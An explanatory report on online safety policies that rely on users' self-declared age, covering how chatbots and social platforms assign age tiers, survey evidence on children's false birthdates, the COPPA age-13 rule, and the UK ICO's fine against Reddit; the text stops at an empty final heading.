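# Safety policies based on a user's self-declared age, and how they fail

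## How a declared age decides which safety rules apply

Many online services, including AI chatbots, apply stricter safety rules to minors than to adults, and use the date of birth a new user enters to decide which rules apply. For example, a 12-year-old born in March 2014 might open an account in December 2026 and enter 2007 as the year of birth. The service then treats the child as a 19-year-old and applies its adult rules from the first session. The declared age rises along with the child's real age, reaching 20 when the child turns 13, so the stricter rules never apply to the account.

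Self-declaration means that the user states an age or birthdate and nothing checks it. It is one form of age assurance, which covers any method, weak or strong, of establishing a user's age or age band. In a survey of organisations by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, 63% used some form of age assurance (ICO, 2024). Self-declaration was the most common method, at 53%.

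### From a birthdate to a set of rules

The birth date a user types is an age signal, which is anything a service accepts as evidence of age. A passport scan or a selfie could also be one. The service uses the signal to place the user in an age band. A chatbot with a minimum age of 13 might have bands for under 13, 13 to 17, and 18 or over. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children and found that such boundaries come mostly from policy and seldom from stages of development. For instance, 13 comes from American child-privacy law and 18 from legal adulthood.

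The service then uses the band to select a policy tier, the content, feature and escalation rules for everyone in that band. On this imagined chatbot, a user who declares an age of 12 gets no account, one who declares 15 gets the minors' tier, and one who declares 19 gets the adult tier.

Ma and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, into the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that follows. With self-declaration, the evaluation only subtracts the stated birth date from the current date. But the resulting claim, "over 18", is the same one a passport check would produce, and the service can't tell the two apart when it applies the rules unless it has recorded the claim's source. Every later stage can then work correctly and still give the wrong result. A company may have trained its chatbot to respond well to distressed teenagers,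 but a 12-year-old who declared an age of 19 won't get those responses.

In its guidelines on protecting minors under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes an age restriction from the method used to determine a user's age. A good restriction can be paired with a bad method, and vice versa.

A tier contains three kinds of rule. Content rules govern what the service shows or, for a chatbot, what it will talk about. Under OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a plan published in September 2025, ChatGPT would not flirt with users under 18, and would not discuss suicide or self-harm with them even in a creative-writing exercise. An adult could still get a short story on those subjects. Content rules require someone to classify the material as well as the users, and then match the two.

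Rules on features and contacts control what the user can do and who can reach them. For a minor, they may turn off live chat or anonymous messaging, or hide the account from strangers. The European Commission notes in the same guidelines that making minors' accounts more private helps reduce unwanted contact.

Escalation rules determine when a service alerts a parent, a human reviewer or the emergency services. According to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT won't talk to teens about suicide any more*, OpenAI planned to try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them, to contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. Such a rule depends more on the user's age tier than a content filter does, because a filter on the adult tier may still catch some of what a child should not see, but a rule about calling a minor's parents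 does not apply to an account that lists its owner as 19.

The plan also included a system for guessing age from how people use ChatGPT, but a declared age still counts. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes content protections for users who say at sign-up that they are under 18.

### Four ways of establishing an age

Users commonly declare their age by entering a birthdate or clicking a button to confirm they are above a certain age. Other ways of establishing age all use evidence beyond the user's word.

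Age verification establishes age from a record, such as an identity document or a bank's data. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In one, the user presents a document, often with a selfie or video to show that its owner is present. In the other, the user logs in to an organisation that already knows their age, such as a bank or mobile provider, and that organisation confirms it.

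Age estimation guesses age from a physical trait, usually a face in a selfie, though a voice can serve too.

Age inference means guessing a user's age from behaviour and account data, such as searches, posts, patterns of play and how long the account has existed. It can run in the background without requiring anything from the user. OpenAI calls its version age prediction.

Services can also combine these, starting with a light check and adding others. The ICO's *Age assurance* calls such combinations "waterfall techniques".

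Usage is less consistent than these definitions suggest. Ma and colleagues found the term "age verification" in 74% of the publications they reviewed, where it covered everything from inspecting a government document to accepting a self-reported birthdate. Lueks and colleagues, by contrast, leave self-declaration out of their assessment because they say it enforces no age assurance at all. So "age verification" in a company's policy or a statute could mean a passport check or just a box to tick.

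### Right tier, wrong tier

Whatever the method, a user is either a minor or an adult and gets one tier or the other, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Service applies the minors' tier | Service applies the adult tier |
|---|---|---|
| **User is a minor** | Correct | Minor-as-adult error: the child talks about suicide and no alert goes to a parent |
| **User is an adult** | Adult-as-minor error: the adult cannot use lawful material or features | Correct |

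The bottom-left cell gives the usual consequence of classifying an adult as a child, but some adults may want to be classified that way. The ICO warns that inaccurate checks may deny young adults services they are entitled to use, and may also let adults classified as children into communities meant only for under-18s. The first outcome is an annoyance to the adult, while the second is a danger to other people. The annoyance is the main concern on a service where users mostly talk to a machine, but the danger may matter at least as much where users talk to each other.

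How much either error matters depends on what the tier controls. Ma and colleagues observe that a wrongful refusal may cause a brief delay at one website and prevent a lawful purchase at another, while a wrongful admission may give a user access to a personalised feed or a regulated product. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show these differences because it counts minor and serious mistakes equally.

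Methods of determining age also differ in which error they tend to make. Self-declaration mostly misclassifies minors as adults, because few adults have a reason to understate their age at sign-up. A service that starts estimating age from faces or behaviour, and treats doubtful cases as minors, will catch some of those children but will also restrict adults who gave their true birthdate.

### Why a typed birthdate is weak evidence

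Under self-declaration, the only evidence of a user's age comes from the user, who has a reason to falsify it. A 12-year-old who enters their real birth date at sign-up can't get an account. If they enter a date that makes them 15, they get a restricted account, and if they enter one that makes them 19, which is just as easy, they get the full service.

A self-declared age is what economists call cheap talk. It takes the sender no effort, the receiver cannot check it, and it is informative only to the extent that both want the same result. An adult and the service both want the adult to get the adult tier, but a child trying to get past the restrictions wants a result that the service does not.

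Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new users are minors, that half of those minors claim to be adults, and that all 80 adults tell the truth. The adult tier then holds 90 people, 10 of them minors, or about 11%. The minors' tier holds the other 10 minors. In general, if a share *m* of new users are minors, a fraction *l* of those minors lie, and all adults tell the truth, minors make up *ml* / (*ml* + 1 − *m*) of the adult tier. If every minor lies, this share equals *m*, the same as among all new users, so asking for a birthdate does nothing to separate minors from adults.

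A declared age of 15 is good evidence that a user is a minor, except on services where adults go looking for children. Declaring an age of 19 does little to show that a user is an adult, because some 12-year-olds enter it too.

*l* probably rises with the difference between the tiers, because the more a service restricts declared minors, the more a minor gains by claiming to be an adult. A company that tightens its teen rules but still relies on a self-declared birthdate may therefore protect fewer teenagers, though it protects those more strictly. Many surveys have measured how many children give false dates under the age-13 rule.

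The ICO notes that a parent may be the one who enters the false information. Ma and colleagues cite research in which parents often help children get past age checks and see this as part of their job as parents. An age check designed on the assumption that the lie is an attack by the child will be wrong about those households.

Regulators have largely accepted the argument from incentives. Ofcom and the ICO, the UK's communications and data protection regulators, agree in *Age Assurance* (2026) that self-declaration alone is not an effective way to determine age or keep out underage users, because it is easy to get round. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, is a little more guarded, repeating its "serious doubts" about the method in the context of high-risk processing of personal data (EDPB, 2025).

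### The case for self-declaration

That qualification about risk matters, because self-declaration has real advantages over everything that might replace it.

Self-declaration collects only a birthdate or a ticked box, which is less than any other method needs. Lueks and colleagues point out that in a document check, the verifying party almost always learns everything in the person's document, not just their age, and often receives a photo or video of them. Age inference works better the more a company knows about its users, so it gives companies a reason to collect more data. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, only about 38% of adults were comfortable with sharing a face scan or voice print to prove their age, and only about 16% were comfortable with technology that tracks their online activity to guess it.

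Self-declaration also excludes nobody for lack of identity documents, since users only have to type a date. According to an American estimate in the same study, 11% of adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driver's licence or similar photo ID. German law requires an identity document only from the age of 16. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors may not have a document that a given system accepts.

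Asking users for their date of birth works when they answer truthfully. A 14-year-old who enters their real date of birth is placed in the minors' tier immediately, without a scan. If the service stopped asking, it would have to identify that teenager some other way.

The Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, argues in its *ORG submission to the Information Commissioner's Office* that services should keep self-declaration where the alternative would interfere more seriously with users' privacy, and reserve document-based verification for high-risk situations. The position of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is fairly close. According to its *Risk assessment and age assurance*, self-declaration may be appropriate where a service's handling of personal information poses minimal risk to children. For a high-risk service, it is not appropriate on its own but can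 form part of an effective combination of methods. The law firm Wiggin (2024), summarising the ICO's updated opinion for games companies, notes that a service relying on declared ages can also watch for "red flags" that contradict them.

The case for relying on a self-declared age is strongest where the safety rules for different ages barely differ, since a false birthdate then brings a child little benefit or harm. It is much weaker for a chatbot that talks with people about self-harm. The harder problem there is protecting children who enter a false birthdate, and the privacy of typing a date does little to make up for the harm they could suffer.

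A service can also avoid having to determine users' ages by giving everyone the children's protections. Ofcom and the ICO require this for the data protection standards in the UK's Children's Code when a service cannot be certain enough of its users' ages. This removes the reason to lie, and children's privacy settings inconvenience adults little. But if a chatbot applied children's content rules to everyone, it would refuse to help a 50-year-old novelist with a scene about suicide.

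The replacements for a typed birthdate can fail too. Lueks and colleagues point out that where a service or device stores the result of a check, a child can get past it by having one older person pass it once. The nine cases below come from laws, regulators' findings, technical trials and products. They cover how often the age signal is wrong, what happens to people who are put in the wrong tier, and whether documents, face scans and guesses from behaviour improve on a typed birthdate enough to justify the burden on everyone else.

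## The age-13 rule and the false birthdates it produced

Most general online services set their minimum age at 13 because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American privacy law. Congress passed it in 1998, and the detailed rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, followed in 2000. COPPA requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, but it doesn't forbid children to use any website. Because opening an account involves giving personal information, a child under 13 needs a parent's consent to open one.

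It is unclear why legislators chose 13, according to *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011). Earlier versions of the bill used other ages, and public-interest groups urged the committee to settle on 13. Legislators wanted the law to protect children from predatory marketing and from strangers who might use their data to find them, and to let parents decide who could collect that data.

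### Why it pays not to know

A website aimed at children has to follow COPPA from its first user. A general-audience service such as Facebook or Gmail has to follow it only once it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. If the company could have found out but didn't, it has no duty to ask a parent.

Suppose an 11-year-old tries to join a general-audience service. If she enters her real birthdate, the company knows her age and must either get a parent's consent or turn her away. Getting consent is expensive because the company has to establish that the person agreeing is the parent, then handle a child's data under rules that carry heavy fines. Most general-audience services therefore turn the child away. In 2011, Facebook showed the message "Sorry, you are ineligible to sign up for Facebook." If she enters a date that makes her 13, the company has no actual knowledge of her age,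 has no obligations to her parents and gains a user.

The birthdate question therefore helps the company by keeping out children who answer honestly and by recording that every other user claimed to be old enough. A company that tested those claims would have to pay for the tests and remove the children it discovered or contact their parents. A competitor that only asked for a birthdate would keep its underage users and still comply with the law. As boyd and colleagues point out, Facebook complied with COPPA while millions of children under 13 were using it.

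Facebook did remove some underage users. One of its advisers said in 2011 that it removed 20,000 a day. On its reporting form, Facebook promised to delete a child's account if the child was "reasonably verifiable as under 13", but warned that it might not be able to act if the age wasn't verifiable. Facebook responded to reports from other people, but COPPA gave it no reason to look for underage users itself.

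In the FTC's 2005 review of the rule, two commenters said that some children lied about their age, though neither could say how many. Others replied that this wasn't a problem in practice if sites followed FTC staff's advice to ask for age neutrally, without hinting at the right answer, and to set a cookie that stops a child from going back and entering another date. These measures work against a child who thinks of lying only after an honest answer is refused, but not against one whose friends have already told her which year to enter. The FTC considered the question again in 2010 and recommended no particular action either time.

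COPPA worked better on sites made for children. Companies such as Webkinz and Club Penguin either limited their features or built ways to get parental consent. A study by the Center for Media Education a year after the law was enacted found that websites were collecting significantly less data about children. False birthdates are mainly a problem on general-audience services, which children's classmates and relatives used.

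### The FTC's changes in 2025 and 2026

COPPA also discouraged age checks more directly. To find out whether a user is 10, a service has to collect something from her, such as a selfie. If she is 10, the service has collected a child's personal information without a parent's consent. The FTC's 2025 amendments to the COPPA Rule slightly worsened this conflict by adding biometric identifiers, such as facial templates, to the information the rule protects. They left the actual-knowledge test in place.

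On 25 February 2026 the FTC announced that it won't bring a COPPA case against a general-audience or mixed-audience service that collects personal information solely to determine a user's age. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz summarizes the conditions in *FTC issues COPPA policy statement on age verification*. The service must use and keep the data only to determine age, give clear notice, protect the data and make sure its vendors do too, and choose a reasonably accurate method.

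The statement is a promise about enforcement. It amends neither the Act nor the rule, as the trade publication PPC Land notes in *FTC gives age verification tech a COPPA enforcement shield*, so a later commission could presumably withdraw it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reports a planned review of the rule itself in *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*.

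The new policy makes it safer for a service to check a user's age, but doesn't reduce what the service must do once it knows the user is a child. At an FTC workshop in January 2026, the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, emphasised that age verification creates no new obligations under COPPA and helps companies identify when existing ones apply, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That is accurate, but companies hesitate to verify ages because they would then have to meet those obligations. A service that scans a user's face and finds that the user is 10 now has actual knowledge, and has to ask a parent for consent or close the account. If COPPA were the only law that mattered, a company that wanted to keep its youngest users would still do best not to check their ages.

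Pressure to check users' ages comes from other laws. In *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes state laws and foreign regimes that are also pushing age checks, and warns that state privacy laws may still apply to the data a check collects. A company that has to check ages in one place no longer has to worry that doing so will breach COPPA in another. I think that is most of what the policy achieves, and it leaves self-declaration lawful for everyone else.

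### The parents who helped

By 2011, children under 13 were clearly using Facebook, but estimates of how many differed widely. The measurement firm comScore estimated that 3.6 million of the site's 153 million monthly American visitors were under 12, while Consumer Reports estimated that 7.5 million of its 20 million active minors were under 13. boyd and colleagues wanted to know whether these children were deceiving their parents as well as the company.

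The polling firm Harris Interactive ran the survey online from 5 to 14 July 2011, with 1,007 American parents and guardians aged 26 or over who had a child between 10 and 14 at home. Respondents came from an opt-in panel that offered entry to a prize draw, and the researchers excluded people who worked in the software industry. A parent with several children in the age range answered about the one closest to 12. The researchers weighted the answers to match the national population of such parents.

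Among parents of 10-year-olds, 19% said their child had a Facebook account. The figure was 32% for 11-year-olds and 55% for 12-year-olds. Across the whole sample, 36% said their child had joined before turning 13.

About 84% of parents whose child had an account knew about it when the child signed up. Among parents who knew that their child was joining under age, 68% helped create the account. Those who helped made up between a fifth and a quarter of all the parents surveyed.

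Of the parents who had helped an underage child, 90% said that Facebook had a minimum age. Among all parents who believed there was a minimum age, only 45% put it at 13, and 35% thought it was a recommendation. When the researchers asked why Facebook had one, the most common answer was a version of "I don't know". Others mentioned adult content or sexual predators, and only two parents mentioned privacy. Parents seem to have treated a data-protection rule as something like a film rating, which they could reasonably overrule for a mature child.

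Of the parents surveyed, 78% could name a situation in which they would let their child open an account below a service's age limit. The most common reason was school (54%), followed by contact with relatives (48%). Only 9% would allow it because classmates were using the service. Half would allow it only under supervision. Yet 89% thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and the average age they wanted was 14.9, almost two years above the existing limit.

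These figures come from parents, so they miss children with secret accounts. The researchers compared them with a Pew survey from the same period, in which 45% of online 12-year-olds said they used a social network, and concluded that most parents had an accurate idea of their children's use. However, the parent survey used an opt-in panel, and its question about breaking age limits was partly hypothetical.

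The study also can't show what children would have done without the age limit. The limit led many to lie about their age, but other evidence suggests that it kept others from joining until they were older. In the Pew survey, use of social networks rose from 45% at age 12 to 82% at 13. A European survey, EU Kids Online, found that under-13s generally used social networks more in countries where the leading network had no age limit.

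boyd and colleagues argue that this defeated the law's own purpose. Facebook collected the children's data without the formal consent COPPA was meant to secure, and it had no reason to offer them a version suited to their age, because on paper they were older. The researchers recommend that lawmakers avoid age-based privacy rules altogether. That goes further than their survey can take them. It shows what happened when a ban rested on a typed birthdate, and it didn't test a service that checked ages or made parental consent easy to give.

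### What age the accounts show

The American survey measured how many children had accounts, but not the ages listed on those accounts. Ofcom calls this listed age the "user age" and began estimating it in 2022.

| | July 2022 (pilot) | August 2023 (wave 1) | January 2024 (wave 2) | August 2024 (wave 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 1,039 | 1,540 | 1,542 | 1,476 |
| Aged 8–17 with a user age of 18 or over | 32% | 22% | 21% | 22% |
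| Aged 8–15 with a user age of 16 or over | 47% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| Aged 8–12 with a user age of 16 or over | 39% | 31% | 36% | 34% |
| Aged 8–12 with a user age of 18 or over | 23% | 19% | 20% | 17% |

The 2022 figures come from Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) and the others from Ofcom's *Children’s User Age Wave 3*. All percentages are of children with their own social media profile. The 2022 figures cover the full sample, while those for the later waves cover only the children whose user age Ofcom could work out.

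Ofcom warns against comparing its pilot with the three later waves, so the drop from 32% to 22% doesn't show that children became more honest. In 2023 Ofcom began asking whether children had changed the birthdate on a profile since setting it up, because ignoring such changes could overstate the number of older user ages. It also increased the number of named platforms from six to ten and changed polling companies from Yonder to YouGov. Some children in the pilot may have been thinking of YouTube Kids, which younger children are allowed to use. The small changes in these overall figures between the three later waves weren't statistically significant.

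The children answered through their parents' YouGov accounts, after parent and child had both consented. The central question was "What date of birth was used when your profile was set up?" Children could choose their real date of birth, their real birthday in an earlier year, a random date, or somebody else's date of birth. They then said how old that date had made them when the profile was set up. Children who had since changed the date answered a separate question about the current one, with a reminder that "you won't get in trouble for answering truthfully".

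Ofcom calculated the user age by adding the number of years the child had held the profile to the age entered at sign-up. According to Ofcom's *Children’s Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*, it assumed a sign-up age of 13 if a child reported a lower one, since the platforms would have rejected it. In wave 3, Ofcom also had to estimate a starting age for the 20% of children who couldn't remember what they had entered.

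Ofcom describes the results as minimum estimates, partly because children may not want to admit to being on a platform under age. But its method also raises the totals, because it counted the oldest user age when a child had different ages on different platforms, as 26% did in wave 3. The 22% is therefore the share of children with at least one adult profile. The share on any single platform was usually lower: 15% on Snapchat, 18% on TikTok, 19% on Instagram and 21% on Facebook. These figures are more useful to a company that wants to know how many of its own young users have an adult account.

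Many of the children in Ofcom's August 2024 figure of 22% may never have claimed to be adults, although the BBC's *'It's so easy to lie'* reported it as the share of 8- to 17-year-olds who lie that they are 18 or over. Some children do use an adult age, including every pupil in a group that BBC reporters spoke to at a school in Glasgow. Myley, a 15-year-old there, said she entered her real day and month and then scrolled back ten years.

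### How a false birthdate ages

Ofcom illustrates this with an imaginary boy called Adam. At 8, he joins a platform with a birthdate that makes him 13. Five years later he is 13, but his account lists him as 18, so the platform will show him adult content.

A child who signs up at age *a* and claims to be exactly the minimum age, *M*, will have an adult account at age *a* + (18 − *M*). With a minimum of 13, that is five years after signing up.

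| Real age when the child claims to be 13 | Real age when the account turns 16 | Real age when the account turns 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 13 |
| 9 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 11 | 14 | 16 |
| 12 | 15 | 17 |

Every child in this table claimed to be exactly 13, the minimum age. A child who joined at 10 is under adult rules for three years, from 15 to 18. In the 2011 American survey, 12-year-olds with Facebook accounts had joined at an average age of 11.1. If they also claimed to be 13, their accounts listed them as 18 when they were about 16.

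A child who gave a false birthdate to join a service before she was 13 no longer needs to lie once she reaches that age. If she joins another service with her real birthdate, that service will put her in the right age group. But the first account will keep the false date unless she goes back and changes it, and by then correcting it might mean losing features she already has.

In August 2024, 28% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a TikTok profile and 14% of those with a YouTube profile told Ofcom that they had changed the birthdate on their profile. Ofcom suggests that some may have lowered their age after seeing unsuitable material, or changed it after the platform queried it. Others may have misunderstood the question and been remembering when a site refused their real birthdate and they tried an older one. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as the share of children who corrected a false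 birthdate.

Where nobody checks birthdates, a higher minimum age makes the ageing problem worse, because children who lie to get in reach the adult tier sooner. In June 2026 the British government announced that it intended to stop social media platforms from offering their services to under-16s, according to *Children's Circumvention Behaviours Online*, a report from its technology department, DSIT. With a minimum of 16, a 10-year-old who claims to be just old enough would have an adult account at 12, instead of at 15 with a minimum of 13. The limit would still protect the children it kept out.

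AI chatbots are newer, so the same process has had less time to work. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. If a child claimed to be 13 that day, the age on the account will reach 18 between December 2026 and November 2027. Almost all the minors who hold adult chatbot accounts today must therefore have claimed to be at least 14 when they joined, and many probably claimed to be adults. Children who claimed to be 13 will start to be treated as adults during 2027, unless the service uses other evidence of age. There may be many of them, since Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) identifies growing use of AI as one of the main changes in British children's media lives.

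### Counting evasion after the checks began

Ofcom surveyed 1,793 children in January and February 2025 for the fourth wave of its user-age survey. In May, citing minimal changes between the six-monthly waves, it proposed running the survey once a year, with a fifth wave in early 2026 (*Notification of proposed changes to the Children’s Online User Ages research*, 2025). Ofcom then cancelled the fifth wave, explaining in *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* that estimating user ages by this method was "no longer feasible" with a changing online landscape and new child-protection codes in force.

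Ofcom's method of calculating ages suggests a reason for the cancellation. It assumed that the user's age on an account was the age entered at sign-up plus the years since. A platform that estimates ages from faces or behaviour may move a child to another tier regardless of the stored birthdate, and the child may not know. The cancellation therefore makes sense, but it also ended the only series that could have shown whether fewer children held adult accounts after July 2025, when the child-safety duties in the UK's Online Safety Act took effect.

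The remaining evidence comes from surveys that ask children whether they have got round an age check, and the results differ widely. Ofcom found that 5% had and another 16% believed they could, according to the trade site PocketGamer.biz in *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. *The Online Safety Act*, a 2026 report by the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, reports that 32% had got round one.

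Ofcom and Internet Matters surveyed children of similar ages, so age can't explain the sixfold gap. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) covers ages 8 to 17 and draws on several studies. The main one is a tracker survey that ran before and after the duties began, most recently in November and December 2025. Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, according to Euronews (2026).

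Much of it probably comes from how bypassing is defined. The 32% in the Internet Matters report includes the 13% of children who had entered a false birthdate and the 9% who had used someone else's login. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body for companies that sell age checks, objects in *Response to Internet Matters report* that false birthdates, the most common method, are not a failure of age assurance. It has a point, because a child who types a false year into an unchecked box hasn't defeated a face scan. The distinction matters less for the child's safety, because the account ends up in the wrong age tier either way.

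Even excluding both groups, at least 10% of children got past a check by some other means, such as a video of another person's face or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location. That is twice Ofcom's figure of 5%, but the percentage also depends on which children are counted. Ofcom found that 51% of children had been asked to prove their age, so if the 5% who bypassed a check all came from that group, they make up about 10% of the children who faced one.

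Even the 13% figure for false birthdates looks much too low. About half of a sample aged 9 to 16 is under 13, and in Ofcom's 2022 survey 60% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used the big platforms had their own profile. Together, these figures suggest that around 30% of the Internet Matters sample had a false birthdate on an account, or somewhat fewer after allowing for supervised children's accounts. Many children may not think of a false birthdate as bypassing anything. Others may have had a parent enter it, since up to two-thirds of the underage children in the 2022 survey had help from a parent or guardian with a profile. Self-reports of bypassing are therefore a poor guide to how many declared ages are false, and the older surveys of users' ages remain the better evidence.

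Parents are still helping their children get past age checks. Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks* reports that one in six parents told Internet Matters they had done so, not far below the share in the American survey 15 years earlier. One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil to fool a face scan. The scan put him at 15, old enough to pass a minimum age of 13 but still in the minors' tier. If he had instead typed a birthdate that made him 15, his account's listed age would have reached 18 when he was actually 15.

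## The UK Children's Code and the Reddit fine

An age-appropriate design code sets standards for how online services handle children's data and design their features. It applies to services that children are likely to use, so a company can't avoid its duties by leaving ages unchecked. COPPA's duties for general-audience services, by contrast, depend on the company's actual knowledge that a user is a child.

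The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, came into force on 2 September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. It treats everyone under 18 as a child. Its 15 standards include requirements that a child's settings be private and location tracking be off by default, and that a service not nudge children into giving away data it doesn't need.

A company that departs from the Code doesn't automatically break the law. But the ICO must consider the Code when it decides whether a company has complied with the UK GDPR, the country's general data-protection law, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*.

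### Age bands, and a way to do without them

The Code divides childhood into five bands: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. Unlike most age boundaries, these roughly follow stages of development, such as learning to read and moving to secondary school. The bands mainly affect how a service should explain things to its users. If a 4-year-old tries to change a privacy setting, the Code recommends an audio or video message telling the child to leave it alone or get a parent. A 16-year-old should get information suited to that age and can then decide whether to change the setting.

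A service can adapt to these bands only if it knows which one a user belongs to. The Code's third standard therefore lets a service either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that fits the risks its data use creates for children, or apply the Code's standards to every user.

Under the first option, the evidence of age a service needs depends on what the service does. A typed birthdate might be enough for a drawing app that stores only a username, while a service that builds advertising profiles and lets strangers message each other needs something stronger. The Code sets no maximum error rate, so each company judges for itself what evidence is enough, and the ICO may later disagree.

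Under the second option, a service doesn't need to know a user's age. Suppose a photo-sharing service turns off location sharing only for users who say they are minors. A 12-year-old who claims to be 19 may then reveal where she lives with her first photo. If the service turns location sharing off for everyone, her claimed age doesn't affect that setting. Adults who want location sharing can turn it back on.

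The 12-year-old can also turn the setting back on, so giving everyone the same defaults doesn't settle what should happen when somebody changes one. The Code suggests that a service consider further age checks at that point if the setting is risky enough. This burdens users much less than checking everyone at sign-up, since many never change the setting.

Shared defaults are also little use to a service that bars younger children, because they don't keep those children out. On a service with a minimum age of 13, they cover only the teenagers. According to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026), a service with a minimum age must enforce it with "robust age assurance methods".

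### What Reddit did about age

In 2021 the ICO identified Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, as one of the services that seemed likely to be falling short of the Code. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it did so because the website had no age gate and because a guide produced by the phone company O2 and the children's charity NSPCC had rated it "poor" for children's safety. The ICO announced a formal investigation only on 3 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner’s Office investigation into Reddit over use of children’s data*.

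The ICO fined Reddit £14,472,500 on 23 February 2026 (*Reddit, Inc*, 2026). It announced the fine the next day and published the full notice, about 200 pages long, on 19 March. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the failings ran from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to 8 July 2025, when the ICO issued its provisional findings to Reddit. The breaches are of the UK GDPR itself, because more than two years of that period came before the Children's Code and nearly all of it came before the child-safety duties in the Online Safety Act.

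Reddit's terms barred children under 13. Until July 2025, Reddit did not enforce this ban, and anyone could visit the site. Leiu explains in *ICO’s age assurance expectations and the £14.5m Reddit fine* that users had to declare they were over 18 to see material labelled as adult, but Reddit did not verify their answers.

A 12-year-old could see Reddit's adult content just by claiming to be over 18. One who didn't claim this could still read everything else, so an honest child's protection depended on someone having labelled each adult post correctly. The ICO found a substantial amount of unsuitable material on the site, including pornography and discussions of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

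Reddit also used children's data much as it used everyone else's. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it used the data to choose what appeared in children's feeds, tracked what they did on Reddit and on advertisers' websites, and shared their data with third parties for advertising.

### How many children were there?

According to Leiu, the ICO estimated that about 537,000 children used Reddit in the UK in 2024, around 226,000 of them under 13. Reddit couldn't have counted them from its own records, because it didn't ask for ages at sign-up and people could read without an account.

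The estimate seems plausible on a rough check. The UK has about 800,000 children in each year of age. If all 226,000 were between 8 and 12, they would be about one in 18 children of those ages. The remaining 311,000, aged 13 to 17, would be about one in 13. The true numbers probably aren't far smaller, given how many under-13s have profiles on other platforms. The ICO's case doesn't depend on a precise figure, since half the estimate would still be 113,000 young children.

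Reddit argued that under-13s made up only about 1% of its users and that it hadn't designed the platform to appeal to children, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement*. Reddit thought age checks would have been disproportionate because they would have burdened most users to find a small minority. If the 1% refers to the same 226,000 children, Reddit had around 23 million users in the UK.

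The ICO replied that the number of children was substantial whatever the percentage, and that Reddit could have foreseen that young children would use the site. It gave the number of children at risk priority over the number of other people a check would inconvenience for each child it finds, which at 1% is about 99. This makes Reddit's defence almost useless for any very large platform, since 1% of 23 million people is 230,000 children. A small forum with the same percentage might fare better.

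### Why the ban in the terms did not count

Under the UK GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis to use personal data. The ICO considered three possible bases for Reddit's use of under-13s' data and rejected all of them.

In the UK, a parent must give or authorise consent for a child under 13, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. Reddit asked users to accept advertising and analytics cookies but never checked whether a parent had agreed, so the consent was not valid for children under 13.

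A company can also use the data it needs to fulfil a contract with a user. Reddit made this argument, but the ICO rejected it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the ICO reasoned that Reddit's terms didn't offer the platform to under-13s, so they had no offer to accept and no valid contract.

That left legitimate interests, which lets a company use data for its own purposes if it needs the data and the person's rights don't outweigh its interests. The ICO found that Reddit didn't need under-13s' data to provide them a service, since it offered them none, and that their rights outweighed its interests in any case. Reed Smith notes that in a similar decision in 2023 the ICO rejected consent and contract but didn't address legitimate interests. The Reddit notice therefore rules out a defence that other companies may have been relying on.

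The ban weakened Reddit's position by undermining two of the three arguments. Dropping it probably wouldn't have helped much, because Reddit would still have had to show that its interest in profiling an 11-year-old outweighed the child's rights.

An age check would have kept out most under-13s, leaving Reddit with far less data to justify. But some children will get past any check, and strictly speaking a company has no better legal basis for using their data than Reddit had. The ICO's demand for "robust" checks implies it will tolerate some errors, but a company can't tell from that word how many.

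### The missing risk assessment

A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them, before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people. Reddit had not done one focused on children before January 2025, and the ICO treated this as a separate breach. Reddit allowed 13- to 17-year-olds, so it would have needed an assessment even if it had kept out every child under 13.

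The assessment also matters for the choice of age check. The Code ties how certain a company must be of a user's age to the risk, so a company that hasn't assessed the risk has no basis for saying that a typed birthdate, or no check at all, is good enough. This weakened Reddit's claim to have struck the right balance between young children and its other users, because for most of the period it had no assessment of what those children were exposed to.

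Reddit couldn't rely on its moderators either. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the ICO's position is that moderators mostly act after harmful content is posted, so it stays up until somebody removes it. Moderation can reduce the potential harm, but a company still has its data-protection duties.

### The birthdate question that came afterwards

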